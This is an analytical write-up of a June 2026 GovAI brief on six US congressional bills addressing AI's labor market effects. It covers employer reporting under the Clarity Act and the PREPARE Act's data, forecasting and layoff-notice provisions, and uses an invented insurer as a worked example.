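# GovAI's June 2026 brief on six congressional bills about AI and the labor market

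## What the GovAI brief covers and what it concludes

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, covers six bills in the US Congress that deal with artificial intelligence and jobs. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, published it in June 2026. Some of the bills would improve data on AI's effects on employment, and others would pay for training. Mittal and Manning regard the bills as first steps and are unsure how well they would work.

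GovAI described the underlying problem in an earlier brief, *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*. Some leading AI developers expect AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to surpass people at most cognitive work within a few years. If that happens, many workers will have to change jobs, but nobody can confidently predict which ones, when, or how wages would change. GovAI advised monitoring AI's effects while making society better able to adapt if the change comes quickly.

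The Department of Labor (DOL), which is responsible for federal job training and employment law, would run most of the programs in the six bills. Its Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the monthly unemployment rate and projects future employment by occupation. Two existing laws are also relevant. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN Act) requires larger employers to give notice, generally 60 days, of mass layoffs and plant closings. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) is the main federal law that funds job training. Its programs include separate ones for adults, young people and "dislocated workers", broadly those who have lost a job or are about to, and are unlikely to return to the same line of work.

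### How the authors picked the bills

The brief covers the bills introduced in the House or Senate between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026 that explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on the labor market. All six date from the last four months or so of that period, between 5 November 2025 and 11 March 2026.

Applying the test of explicit aim takes some judgment. In January 2026 the House passed the AI for Main Street Act, which would have small business development centers train and support firms that want to use AI, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). That bill is not among the six, presumably because it is about firms adopting AI and not about what happens to their workers. But the six do include a tax credit for employers who train staff to use AI, which is not very different.

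The brief covers bills as of March 2026, so it leaves out later ones. The *AI Workforce Impact Study Act of 2026*, from June, would have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, study AI's effect on the workforce. In July, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a sponsor of two of the six bills in the brief, proposed the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026).

### The six bills side by side

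Five of the six bills started in the Senate. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would make employers report AI-related layoffs and hires to the Department of Labor. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would add AI to federal surveys, layoff notices and job forecasts. The *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* would combine a federal study with grants to schools and training providers, while the *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026* would pay for pilot projects to retrain workers who have lost, or may lose, their jobs to automation. The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* would set up a commission to study AI's economic effects. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), the tax credit bill, started in the House.

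| Bill | Number and chamber | Introduced | Original sponsors | Main tool | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | S. 3108, Senate | 5 Nov 2025 | Hawley (R-MO), Warner (D-VA) | Quarterly employer reports | None authorized |
| Workforce of the Future Act | S. 3319, Senate | 3 Dec 2025 | Blunt Rochester (D-DE), Hirono (D-HI), Schiff (D-CA) | Study and grants | $250 million, fiscal year 2026 only |
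| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | S. 3339, Senate | 3 Dec 2025 | Banks (R-IN), Hassan (D-NH), Hickenlooper (D-CO), Husted (R-OH) | Data and forecasts | $53.5 million in all, fiscal years 2026–2030 |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | S. 3877, Senate | 12 Feb 2026 | Durbin (D-IL), Warnock (D-GA) | Retraining pilots | $40 million a year for dislocated worker grants, fiscal years 2026–2030 |
| AI Workforce Training Act | H.R. 7576, House | 13 Feb 2026 | Gottheimer (D-NJ), Lawler (R-NY) | Employer tax credit | Lost tax revenue, depending on take-up |
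| Economy of the Future Commission Act | S. 4046, Senate | 11 Mar 2026 | Warner (D-VA), Rounds (R-SD) | Commission | The commission's own running costs |

An authorization of appropriations in the last column is permission to spend up to the amount shown. A separate spending law must provide the money, and Congress may provide less than it authorized, or nothing. Even if all six bills passed, most of the programs would still need funding.

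The amounts are also small next to what the government already spends on training. The spending bill that Senate appropriators drafted for DOL for fiscal year 2026 includes about $3.98 billion for WIOA and apprenticeships. The PREPARE Act's ten authorizations total $53.5 million over five years, or about $11 million a year, according to the archived text, AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025*. The *Workforce of the Future Act of 2025* would authorize $160 million for education grants and $90 million for training workers. That $90 million is a little over 2 percent of the WIOA and apprenticeship amount, and grantees would spend it over three to five years.

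Two of the bills also have problems with their funding dates. The Workforce of the Future Act authorizes all of its $250 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, so Congress would have to change the year for the authorization to have any effect. The problem is milder for the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, whose Senate text covers fiscal years 2026 through 2030, according to Congress.wiki's *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026*. Congress.wiki summarizes the House text, from Representative Brad Schneider, as covering 2027 through 2031.

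Two of the bills provide no grant money. The Clarity Act authorizes no funding, so BLS would presumably have to collect and publish employers' reports using its existing budget. The tax credit needs no yearly spending law because employers would claim it on their tax returns. Its cost would depend on how many employers claimed it.

### Four bipartisan bills, not six

Four of the six bills are bipartisan, though news summaries of the brief described all six that way. The Workforce of the Future Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act had only Democratic sponsors when they were introduced, and the lead sponsors of their House versions, Emanuel Cleaver and Brad Schneider, are also Democrats. On its summary page, GovAI uses "bipartisan" to describe the concern in Congress about AI and work, not each bill.

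Later cosponsors have not changed the count, as far as public trackers show. BillTrack50 still listed only the three original sponsors of the Workforce of the Future Act in March 2026. The PREPARE Act has gained a Republican, Roger Marshall of Kansas, and now has three Republicans and two Democrats. The Clarity Act is also bipartisan but has less Republican support. A March 2026 copy of the American Institute of Physics page *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* lists two Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans, leaving Josh Hawley as the bill's only Republican backer in the Senate. In the House, Republican James Moylan of Guam joined Democrats Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs on a matching bill, according to the release *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

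A bill with no Republican sponsor or cosponsor has very little chance of passing, because Republicans hold the majority in both chambers and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster.

### How far the bills have got

When a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that handles the subject. The committee can hold a hearing and vote to send the bill to the full chamber, but for most bills it does neither. If a bill leaves committee, both chambers have to pass the same text before it goes to the president. Congress Docket's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* divides this process into seven steps. The PREPARE Act completed the first two, introduction and referral, on the same day in December 2025.

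Four of the six bills went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The tax credit bill went to House Ways and Means, which writes tax law, and the commission bill went to Senate Commerce. The House version of the commission bill went to five committees, each responsible for the parts within its jurisdiction, according to wtfvote.us' *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*.

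A House version of this sort is a companion bill, one with the same or nearly the same text in the other chamber. It lets both chambers work on a proposal at once. Four of the six have one:

- The Workforce of the Future Act has H.R. 6621.
- The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act has H.R. 7585, which Schneider introduced on 13 February 2026, a day after the Senate bill, as Bill Sponsor's *Investing in Tomorrow’s Workforce Act of 2026* shows.
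- The commission bill has H.R. 8345, from April 2026. Its sponsors are a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Sara Jacobs, who announced it in *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026).
- The Clarity Act has H.R. 9352, which dates from 18 June 2026.

In its August 2026 update Steptoe gave no companion for the PREPARE Act or the tax credit.

A companion bill shows interest in a proposal but not much more. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe still listed the Clarity Act, the Workforce of the Future Act, the PREPARE Act and the tax credit as "Introduced", the earliest stage. PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, in a copy from 1 September, listed that bill as still in committee.

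The only visible progress has been on the PREPARE Act. A Senate subcommittee on employment held a hearing about it on 29 July 2026. Jim Banks, the bill's lead sponsor, chaired the hearing, and John Hickenlooper, another sponsor, was the senior Democrat. Witnesses backed the idea of better data, and one of them, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, urged the senators to set common definitions first, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce* describes the senators as "advancing" the legislation, which is too strong a word for holding a hearing without a vote. A friendly hearing in a subcommittee that the sponsor chairs is also weak evidence of support among the other 95 senators.

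The bills have little time left to pass. The 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again from the first step. Steptoe tracks dozens of AI bills in this Congress, and as of August the president had signed only one, a law against non-consensual intimate images.

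Congress could also pass a small bill by adding it to a larger one. The House did this in June 2026, when it passed a bill on chatbot safety for children as part of a bigger package. A few pages of the PREPARE Act could be added to a larger bill in the same way, and this seems the most likely route if any of the six bills becomes law before January.

### What Mittal and Manning conclude

GovAI finds two main priorities across the six bills: better data on AI's effects on the workforce, and training, including pilot programs and evaluations of whether they work. These categories are a bit rough, since the Workforce of the Future Act does some of each and the commission, whose job is to study and recommend, would do neither directly.

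Mittal and Manning doubt that anyone can reliably make the measurements the bills call for, which involve attributing past job losses to AI and forecasting which workers AI is likely to displace. Attribution is hard because layoffs can have several causes. If a company cuts 200 jobs in a year when its sales fell and it also installed new AI software, somebody has to decide how many of the 200 to attribute to AI. The Clarity Act would leave that decision to employers, and the PREPARE Act would have them put a good-faith percentage on certain layoff notices. Under the PREPARE Act, BLS or another body chosen by the Secretary of Labor would make the forecasts.

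In Mittal and Manning's view, pilots, grants and tax credits for training may work well if AI changes work at the pace of earlier technologies. They question whether the programs could grow quickly enough if the effects arrive sooner or are more severe. Under the Workforce of the Future Act, for example, the government's advice to Congress on how to expand its grant programs could come as late as five years after the first grant.

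The two doubts are connected. Under the Workforce of the Future Act, grants would fund training for people in the industries and occupations where a federal study projects the most growth in AI use. If the projection is wrong, the training will go to the wrong people, however good the courses are.

Because nobody knows how AI will reshape work, GovAI sees a risk that Congress will either overreact to fears of job loss and waste money, or underprepare and leave workers without help to build skills and find new jobs. The witnesses at the July hearing mostly did not sound alarmed. Liya Palagashvili, who directs the Labor Policy Project at the Mercatus Center, told senators that early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss". Even if that holds up, a data program at $11 million a year would waste little money. Judging by the sums in the table, the six bills are much more likely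 to do too little than too much. The tax credit may be an exception, because its cost would rise with every employer who claimed it.

Mittal and Manning name four areas for future legislation. The first two are further improvements in measuring AI's effects and stronger versions of existing support for workers, such as unemployment insurance (UI), the joint federal and state system that pays temporary benefits to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. The other two are labor policies that the government can adjust and scale as AI's effects become clearer, and plans for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labor market. The PREPARE Act makes a small start on the last of these through a research hub in DOL that would plan for a range of possible AI impacts, but the bill rules out any new money for the hub.

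## The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act: quarterly reports from employers

S. 3108, which Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced on 5 November 2025, is the oldest of the six bills. It would require large employers to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or were retraining because of AI, and how many jobs they left unfilled because of it.

Short descriptions of the bill sometimes mention disclosure of "AI hiring", meaning the number of people a company hires because of AI. The bill does not cover software that screens job applicants, which other laws address. Connecticut, for example, now requires companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

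### Who would have to report

Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to report from the start. For private companies, the Secretary of Labor would have 180 days after enactment to issue a rule on which ones must report, after consulting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Treasury. The rule must identify categories of private company with a significant workforce, value or effect on employment, and the Secretary must consider thresholds such as number of employees or annual revenue. A cutoff of either 500 or 10,000 employees would seem to fit this wording. The Secretary must also take public comments before issuing the rule, which makes 180 days a tight schedule.

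The bill as introduced defines "Secretary" as the Secretary acting through the head of BLS. BLS, a statistical agency that usually runs surveys, would therefore decide which private companies the law covers.

The bill does not cover state and local governments, and it may also leave out some companies. It borrows its definition of a publicly traded company from a 2021 pandemic relief law, and that definition depends on a stock exchange listing. But a company that has to file reports with the SEC does not count as private, even if it has no listing. A firm that has sold bonds to the public but has no listed shares or listed parent therefore seems to be neither publicly traded nor private under the bill.

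### The four counts

Each employer would report these numbers for the United States and its territories:

- people it laid off during the quarter because AI replaced or automated their work
- people it hired during the quarter because it had brought in AI
- posts that somebody held at some point in the previous quarter and that it has decided not to fill, because AI replaced or automated the work
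- people it is retraining, or helping to retrain, because of AI

In all four, "because" stands for the bill's phrase "substantially due", so an employer leaves out a layoff in which AI played only a small part.

A November 2025 summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis misstates this test, saying that companies report the number of people laid off that "has substantially increased due to AI". A company that laid off 100 people because of AI every quarter would then have no increase to report, whereas under the bill's actual text it would report 100 each time.

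The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law. Roughly, AI is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. This covers both chatbots and the fraud-detection models that banks have used for many years.

Employers would attach codes from the North American Industry Classification System, the standard federal list of industries. The codes don't identify occupations. An insurer would presumably enter 524, for insurance carriers and related activities, so readers couldn't tell whether it had laid off claims clerks or programmers. *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), a release from Senator Warner's office, says the bill would show "what jobs are being eliminated", but that would require the Secretary to use a catch-all clause that allows extra questions. The Secretary would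 need the same clause to ask for an employer's total headcount or total layoffs, and without those figures it is hard to tell whether 100 layoffs is a lot.

### One company's quarter

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented insurance company with shares on the New York Stock Exchange, has an eventful second quarter.

| What happened from April to June | Number | Where it goes in Larkfield's report |
|---|---|---|
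| Layoffs of claims clerks after an AI system took over reading claim forms | 120 | Layoffs |
| New engineers and reviewers to run and check that system | 25 | Hires |
| Decision to leave customer service posts empty, after the holders quit in March, because a chatbot takes the calls | 30 | Unfilled posts |
| Remaining clerks on a course about working with the AI system | 50 | Retraining |
| Layoffs at a sales office, where sales had fallen and AI had begun to draft the quotes | 60 | Layoffs, if Larkfield decides they were "substantially due" to AI |
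| Cancellation of new posts at a planned call center, because of the chatbot | 35 | Nowhere |
| Jobs at an outside call center, lost when Larkfield ended its contract because of the chatbot | 200 | Nowhere |
| Layoffs of programmers in Dublin because of AI coding tools | 15 | Nowhere |

The 35 canceled posts would go unreported because nobody ever held them. This omission is serious because a growing company that used AI to avoid hiring could report zero job losses every quarter, even though job seekers would find fewer openings.

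Larkfield would not report the 200 call center workers because they were never its employees. Their own employer might have to report them, if the bill covers that company, but it may know only that it lost a client. The Dublin programmers fall outside the bill because they worked abroad. The four counts also leave out any cuts Larkfield made to people's hours or pay because of AI.

The count of unfilled posts has further problems because it refers to the previous quarter. If a service agent quit in December and Larkfield waited until May to decide against a replacement, the post would never be counted, because nobody held it between January and March. Companies often leave vacancies open for months before giving up on them, so such omissions could be common even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

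The same wording could also lead employers to count a job twice. Larkfield's 120 claims clerks held their posts between January and March, and Larkfield has decided not to fill those posts because of AI. Under a literal reading of the bill, Larkfield would report the clerks as layoffs and their posts as unfilled. If the clerks left in May, the posts would qualify again in the next report, since somebody held them between April and June. The sponsors surely did not intend this, and BLS could probably fix it in the form's instructions.

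Larkfield's net job loss, calculated as layoffs plus unfilled posts minus hires, is 125 without the sales office. It rises to 185 if Larkfield also attributes the sales layoffs to AI. Counting the clerks' posts twice, again without the sales office, gives 245. The total number of American jobs lost because of Larkfield's AI is 360, which is the original 125 plus the canceled posts and the jobs lost at the outside call center.

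### From company reports to published figures

Employers would have 30 days after the end of each quarter to report. BLS would have 60 days after the quarter ends to publish a summary and the underlying data on its website and send the summary to Congress. For the quarter ending on 30 June, Larkfield's deadline would be 30 July and BLS's would be 29 August. The report for the last quarter would also cover the whole calendar year. Adding up the four quarterly retraining figures would not give the number of workers retrained that year, because it would count a worker on a year-long course four times.

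Every other quarter, BLS would also have to analyze the "net impact" over the latest two quarters, using any other relevant data it has. The bill has no formula for this. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* mistakenly calls these twice-yearly analyses "biennial", which means once every two years.

The bill's dates have a small drafting problem. Each quarterly summary has to cover the disclosures that employers submit "during the quarter", but Larkfield would submit its figures for April to June in July, the start of the next quarter. Taken literally, the bill would let BLS hold those figures for the July-to-September summary, due on 29 November, though the sponsors presumably meant them to appear in the summary due on 29 August.

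Instead of creating a new form, BLS could add the questions to one of its existing surveys, or work with the Census Bureau to add them to a Census survey, and let employers comply by answering. This would spare companies some paperwork, but it does not fit well with the rest of the bill. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, the BLS survey that tracks hires and layoffs, goes to a sample of workplaces, whereas the bill requires figures from every covered employer. The law on Census surveys generally forbids publishing an individual company's answers, while the bill requires BLS to publish the data behind its reports, and nothing in the bill reconciles the two.

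### What the text leaves out

The bill does not define "substantially due." It could mean that AI was the main cause, that the layoff would not have happened without AI, or only that AI was one important cause among several. Larkfield's 60 sales layoffs might count under the last meaning but not the first. BLS could issue guidance, but the bill does not require it to. GovAI leaves open the harder question of whether employers could reliably attribute layoffs to AI even with a clear definition.

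The bill also sets no penalty for a company that reports late or not at all, and it gives nobody a new right to sue. A March 2026 draft AI law from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would require similar quarterly reports but add civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation and let both the government and private individuals sue, according to CFO Dive. Under the Clarity Act, a company that knowingly sent in false numbers might still break the general federal law against lying to the government. But because the bill doesn't define "substantially due," a company could defend almost any number, including zero.

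The bill also does not authorize any money. An AI-written summary on LegisTrack, a bill-tracking website, lists "Authorizes $10M annually for implementation" among the bill's key points, but that figure does not appear in the text.

For private companies, the Secretary has to set up procedures that protect proprietary and personal information. The bill has no equivalent for listed companies, and its requirement to publish underlying data applies to their reports too. The bill neither requires BLS to name companies nor forbids it. This ought to matter a great deal to employers, since a searchable list of companies would attract embarrassing press coverage each quarter and a table of industry totals would not.

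### The sponsors' case and the objections

Warner argues that Congress needs good data before it can make good policy. Hawley is more alarmed, and in the press release from Warner's office he cites experts who think AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The release does not name them, though Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had given the same range earlier in 2025. The bill's reports could not test that forecast directly, because they would not show whether laid-off workers found new jobs. They might still give an early sign if layoffs began to climb quickly.

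The main published critique is *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion* (2025), by David Kertai of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Kertai argues that AI usually helps with parts of a job and seldom replaces all of it, so companies could not say which losses it caused and would report inconsistent figures. Kertai also objects that the government already collects data on layoffs, and that companies might delay using AI to stay off a public list.

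Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, also makes the last point. Kertai's think tank is affiliated with the foundation, so the two critics are not really independent of each other. "This essentially is a scarlet letter," Atkinson told CIO Dive, predicting that people would attack any firm that reported AI job losses. He also complained that companies would have to do the work of counting everything up and then deciding whether AI was wholly or partly responsible.

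Kertai is right that the figures would be inconsistent, at least until somebody defines the test. The complaint about duplication is weaker, because the existing BLS survey counts layoffs and hires but does not record whether AI caused them. The best-known count that includes reasons comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a private firm that tracks announced job cuts. Companies had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21 percent of the total, according to Giella. That figure depends on what companies choose to announce, and it leaves out the people they hired or retrained.

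Some companies may fear stigma, but others have publicly credited AI with job cuts. Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said that AI agents had let the company cut its customer service staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, according to CIO Dive. Representative Steven Horsford, who leads the House version, said of AI in his office's announcement that "too many companies are using it as cover to push workers out." If he is right, some companies would report too many AI layoffs, while Kertai's argument implies that others would report too few, and the bill has no check on either error.

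Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, defended the bill to CIO Dive by pointing out that it also counts the jobs AI creates. That is a fair answer to the charge that the bill treats AI only as a destroyer of jobs. But Valente, too, hoped the senators would define job loss and job creation more clearly before introducing the bill, which they did not do.

Kertai would rather have policymakers set precise criteria for what counts as AI and direct the Census Bureau to use them in its existing business surveys. The bill's survey option already allows something close to this. Kertai suggests the Annual Business Survey, but a yearly survey would be slow to show a sudden change. Still, a slower survey with clear questions would probably be more useful than a quarterly one that every company interprets differently.

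Business groups prefer a third approach, the voluntary data sharing proposed in the Workforce Transparency Act, which Warner also sponsors. In its May 2026 alert, *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection*, the Conference Board, a business membership organization, expects mandatory reports of job losses to worry companies more than that bill. It still advises employers to start documenting how AI affects their staffing decisions, in case Congress makes reporting compulsory.

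### The House version and the bill's prospects

Horsford's version, H.R. 9352, came more than seven months after the Senate bill. The sponsors had time to respond to the criticism but seem to have changed nothing of substance. The 30 April 2026 draft on Horsford's website has the same four counts, the same deadlines and the same gaps as the Senate bill.

On 3 December 2026 Giella still described the two versions only as bills in Congress, and both will lapse in a month. The idea of quarterly reports may not be included in a larger AI bill either. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that two House members released in June, would have employers disclose in layoff notices AI's role in the layoffs, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, which mentions no quarterly reports from companies.

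New York may require reports from employers before Congress does. Its legislature has passed an AI Labor Information Act that would make private employers report how AI is affecting the state's workforce. In August, supporters were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

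## The AI Workforce PREPARE Act: layoff notices and better federal data

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, S. 3339, would require far less of employers than the Clarity Act would. Federal agencies would do most of the work by hiring experts, rewriting survey questions, tracking moves between occupations and forecasting employment. Companies could volunteer data about AI, but their only new duty would concern layoff notices. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to say so in the notice and estimate AI's share of the job losses.

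The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would give the Department of Labor (DOL) 45 days after enactment to invite public comments and 180 days to hold a workshop. Participants would have to include experts who disagree about how much and how fast AI will affect demand for workers, and one session would have to test the Bureau of Labor Statistics' assumptions about AI. DOL would then have 45 days to send Congress a report naming at least five datasets or analyses that it could produce within two years. This consultation is probably worth the wait, even though AI is changing quickly, because there is no agreed way to measure its effect on jobs.

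### What the bill would cost

Each sum in the table covers the whole period from fiscal year 2026 to fiscal year 2030.

| Part of the bill | Section | Authorized |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments and workshops | 101 | $2 million |
| Expert hires | 102 | $6 million |
| Research hub | 103 | None, new money barred |
| Data on job moves, researchers' access to data | 104 | None, new money barred |
| Prize for AI benchmarks | 201 | $7 million |
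| Voluntary data from companies | 202 | $7 million |
| AI questions in federal surveys | 203 | None, new money barred |
| AI in layoff notices | 204 | None |
| Employment forecasts | 301 | $18 million |
| Forecasting prize | 302 | $6 million |
| Report on using the new data in grant programs | 401 | $0.5 million |
| Study of aid for workers who lose jobs to AI | 402 | $1 million |
| Help for states in updating lists of in-demand occupations | 403 | $3 million |
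| Data standards | 404 | $3 million |
| **Total** | | **$53.5 million** |

The employment forecasts and the two prizes would get $31 million, well over half of the funding. The survey questions and the data on job moves, which ought to inform those forecasts, would get no new money, so the Census Bureau and BLS could do that work only by paying for it from their existing budgets.

The $6 million for expert hires is also small for the number of hires allowed. DOL could employ up to 20 specialists at a time in AI, data science and related fields, outside the usual competitive hiring process. They would serve for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. Their base pay could reach the top of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which is more than $160,000 a year. Bonuses and local pay adjustments could raise the total as high as the vice president's pay. Split among 20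 people over four years, $6 million comes to $75,000 each per year. At the top base rate, it would cover about nine people for four years, before bonuses or benefits.

### The research hub

DOL would have 90 days to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would work with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The hub would do scenario planning and publish regular analyses. It could borrow staff from other agencies, states and private companies. The Secretary could fund it with money Congress had provided for training programs or employment research, including BLS's, so a bigger hub could mean less training or fewer statistics.

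DOL has already announced a hub of this kind. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one in July 2025, and the bill closely follows the plan's wording. In late April 2026 DOL's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, still promised a launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reported that by late August the acting Labor Secretary, Keith Sonderling, had named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies that share data with the department.

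The Department of Labor has a hub, but it has yet to show much work. Its undated official page, *AI Workforce Hub*, lists 41 founding partners, presents no findings, and still describes what the hub "will be".

The bill would at least make the hub harder to drop. A later Secretary could abandon a hub that rests only on an action plan, but the bill would require one for four years. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper on what the hub could do, bases its case for a hub on uncertainty: the government might be unprepared for large job losses, or a shortage of skilled people might slow the use of AI. A hub that plans only for the outcome its current leaders expect would do little to address that uncertainty, which is a good reason to put scenario planning in the law.

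### New survey questions and data on job moves

Federal surveys already include questions about AI, but the answers are hard to use. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, found that many of the questions allow only yes-or-no answers, that the questions differ between surveys, and that the answers aren't linked to data on what happened to the firms' workers.

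In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau's frequent survey of companies, nearly 20 percent of firms reported in February 2026 that they had used AI in some part of their business within the past two weeks. The share ranged from 11.1 percent in Arkansas to 28.8 percent in Massachusetts, according to *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers* (2026). These figures don't distinguish minor uses of AI from major ones. An accountant who tidies emails with a chatbot and an insurer that has automated its claims department would both count as users.

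The PREPARE Act would give the Census Bureau and BLS a year to add or improve AI questions in five surveys. The Census Bureau would revise the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Annual Business Survey, and the Current Population Survey (the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate). BLS would revise the Occupational Requirements Survey, which records what jobs require of workers, and the American Time Use Survey, which asks people how they spent a day.

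The questions would cover the type of AI, how often and how heavily people use it, which tasks and occupations it affects most, and how it changes skills, time and output. The agencies could also narrow the surveys' definition of AI, for example to language models. That would help, because the bill otherwise uses the same broad definition as the Clarity Act.

The agencies may not have enough time within the year to turn the workshop's advice into questions for five surveys. If DOL holds the workshop on the last permitted day and takes its full 45 days to report, they would have about 140 days left.

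The bill doesn't require the agencies to link companies' answers to data on hiring or wages, so it would fix only part of the problem Beech describes. The Current Population Survey might provide some of that link anyway. The same households are interviewed repeatedly over 16 months, so researchers could check whether people who use AI heavily at work are more likely than others to change or lose jobs.

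A second project would track where workers go when they leave an occupation. The Census Bureau publishes data on moves from job to job, but not for detailed occupations. The bill would have the bureau run a pilot for at least 15 occupations chosen by DOL, with the first results due 18 months after enactment and at least one quarter's figures each fiscal year after that. If claims clerks were on the list, the data might show how many moved into customer service, into nursing or out of employment, which would help anyone deciding which courses to offer them.

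The Census Bureau may never run this pilot. It can publish a report on the obstacles instead if it finds that the pilot is impractical or would cost much more than it is worth. Since the bill bars new money for the pilot, the report looks like the easier choice. Even if the pilot goes ahead, it would end four years after enactment, which leaves time for only a few sets of figures.

### Voluntary data from AI companies

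BLS would also run a program through which companies that build or use AI could share anonymized data on how AI is used at work. The government could use the data only for statistics, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases, and could not release a company's data under freedom of information law. DOL would publish combined figures at least every six months, unless it decided that publishing would do more harm than good. Companies that took part could have their names on a public list but would get little else in return.

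Rogers warned that volunteers may not be typical and may describe their use of AI in a flattering way. The hub's 41 partners are not typical employers. Many sell AI, business software, recruitment or training. They include Walmart and PepsiCo, but few other ordinary large employers and no labor union. The bill tells DOL to develop ways to detect and reduce this bias. Rogers wants a firmer rule that volunteered data must be checked against independent government records before it affects decisions about training money.

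Senator Mark Warner proposed a similar voluntary program with Republican Ted Budd in April 2026. Under their *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, AI providers and their business customers could send DOL aggregate data on how people use AI for broad types of tasks, such as writing, coding or translation. Where feasible, they would break the data down by place and age group. DOL would put the combined data in a public database.

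The bill does not call for figures on layoffs or hiring. Its database might show, for example, that the use of AI for coding had doubled in Texas, but not whether Texas companies employed fewer programmers. The bill also authorizes no money. Companies could submit only information that was at least 91 days old, although Budd spoke of "real-time data" when he introduced the bill.

The Workforce Transparency Act forbids agencies from using a company's decision not to take part against it, but unlike the PREPARE Act, it doesn't explicitly ban using submitted data for enforcement. DOL could go to court over data that a company knowingly and willfully misrepresented.

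OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft support the Workforce Transparency Act, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, 2026). Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, said it would help ground decisions in "evidence rather than speculation". The endorsement commits OpenAI to little, since the bill would not require it to send any data. Still, even partial figures would be useful, because these companies have records of how people use their products that no government survey can match. The bill's most useful provision for workers may be a smaller one, a BLS working group on publishing data that combines age with occupation, which would help show what is happening to people at the start of their careers.

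### AI in layoff notices

The WARN Act applies to employers with 100 or more employees, as Fisher Phillips explain. Its 60-day notice goes to the workers or their union, to the state and to the local government. Two kinds of event trigger it:

- A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of an operating unit within a site, that costs at least 50 people their jobs within 30 days.
- A mass layoff is a cut at a single site that does not result from a plant closing. Within 30 days, it must affect at least 500 people, or at least 50 people who make up 33 percent or more of the site's staff.

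These counts leave out part-time workers, a group that for this purpose also includes most recent hires.

Section 204 of the PREPARE Act would require employers to disclose in the layoff notice if AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. They would also have to state what type of AI they used and how, what percentage of the job losses is attributable to it, and what they did, if anything, to retrain workers first.

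Employers would only have to make these statements in good faith, so an honest estimate would comply even if it was badly wrong. DOL would have 300 days to issue guidance on what makes AI a substantial factor and how to estimate the percentage, and employers' duty would begin a year after enactment. The PREPARE Act is better than the Clarity Act on guidance, because the Clarity Act doesn't require any on what "substantially due" means.

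An employer that leaves out the AI statements could owe workers up to 60 days' back pay and benefits. The WARN Act lets workers sue for that much when an employer breaks its notice rules, and section 204 would add the AI statements to those rules. Courts would have to decide whether this liability applies when a notice came on time but left out the AI statements.

Take Larkfield, the invented insurer that laid off 60 people at a sales office. Suppose the office had 150 full-time staff and the layoffs all take effect on 30 June. Since 60 is 40 percent of 150, this is a mass layoff, and Larkfield has to give notice by 1 May. Sales have fallen by 30 percent, and AI now drafts the quotes. The AI part of the notice might contain the following:

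- AI was a substantial factor in the layoff.
- A language model drafts quotes for customers, which sales staff used to write themselves.
- About 25 percent of the job losses are attributable to AI.
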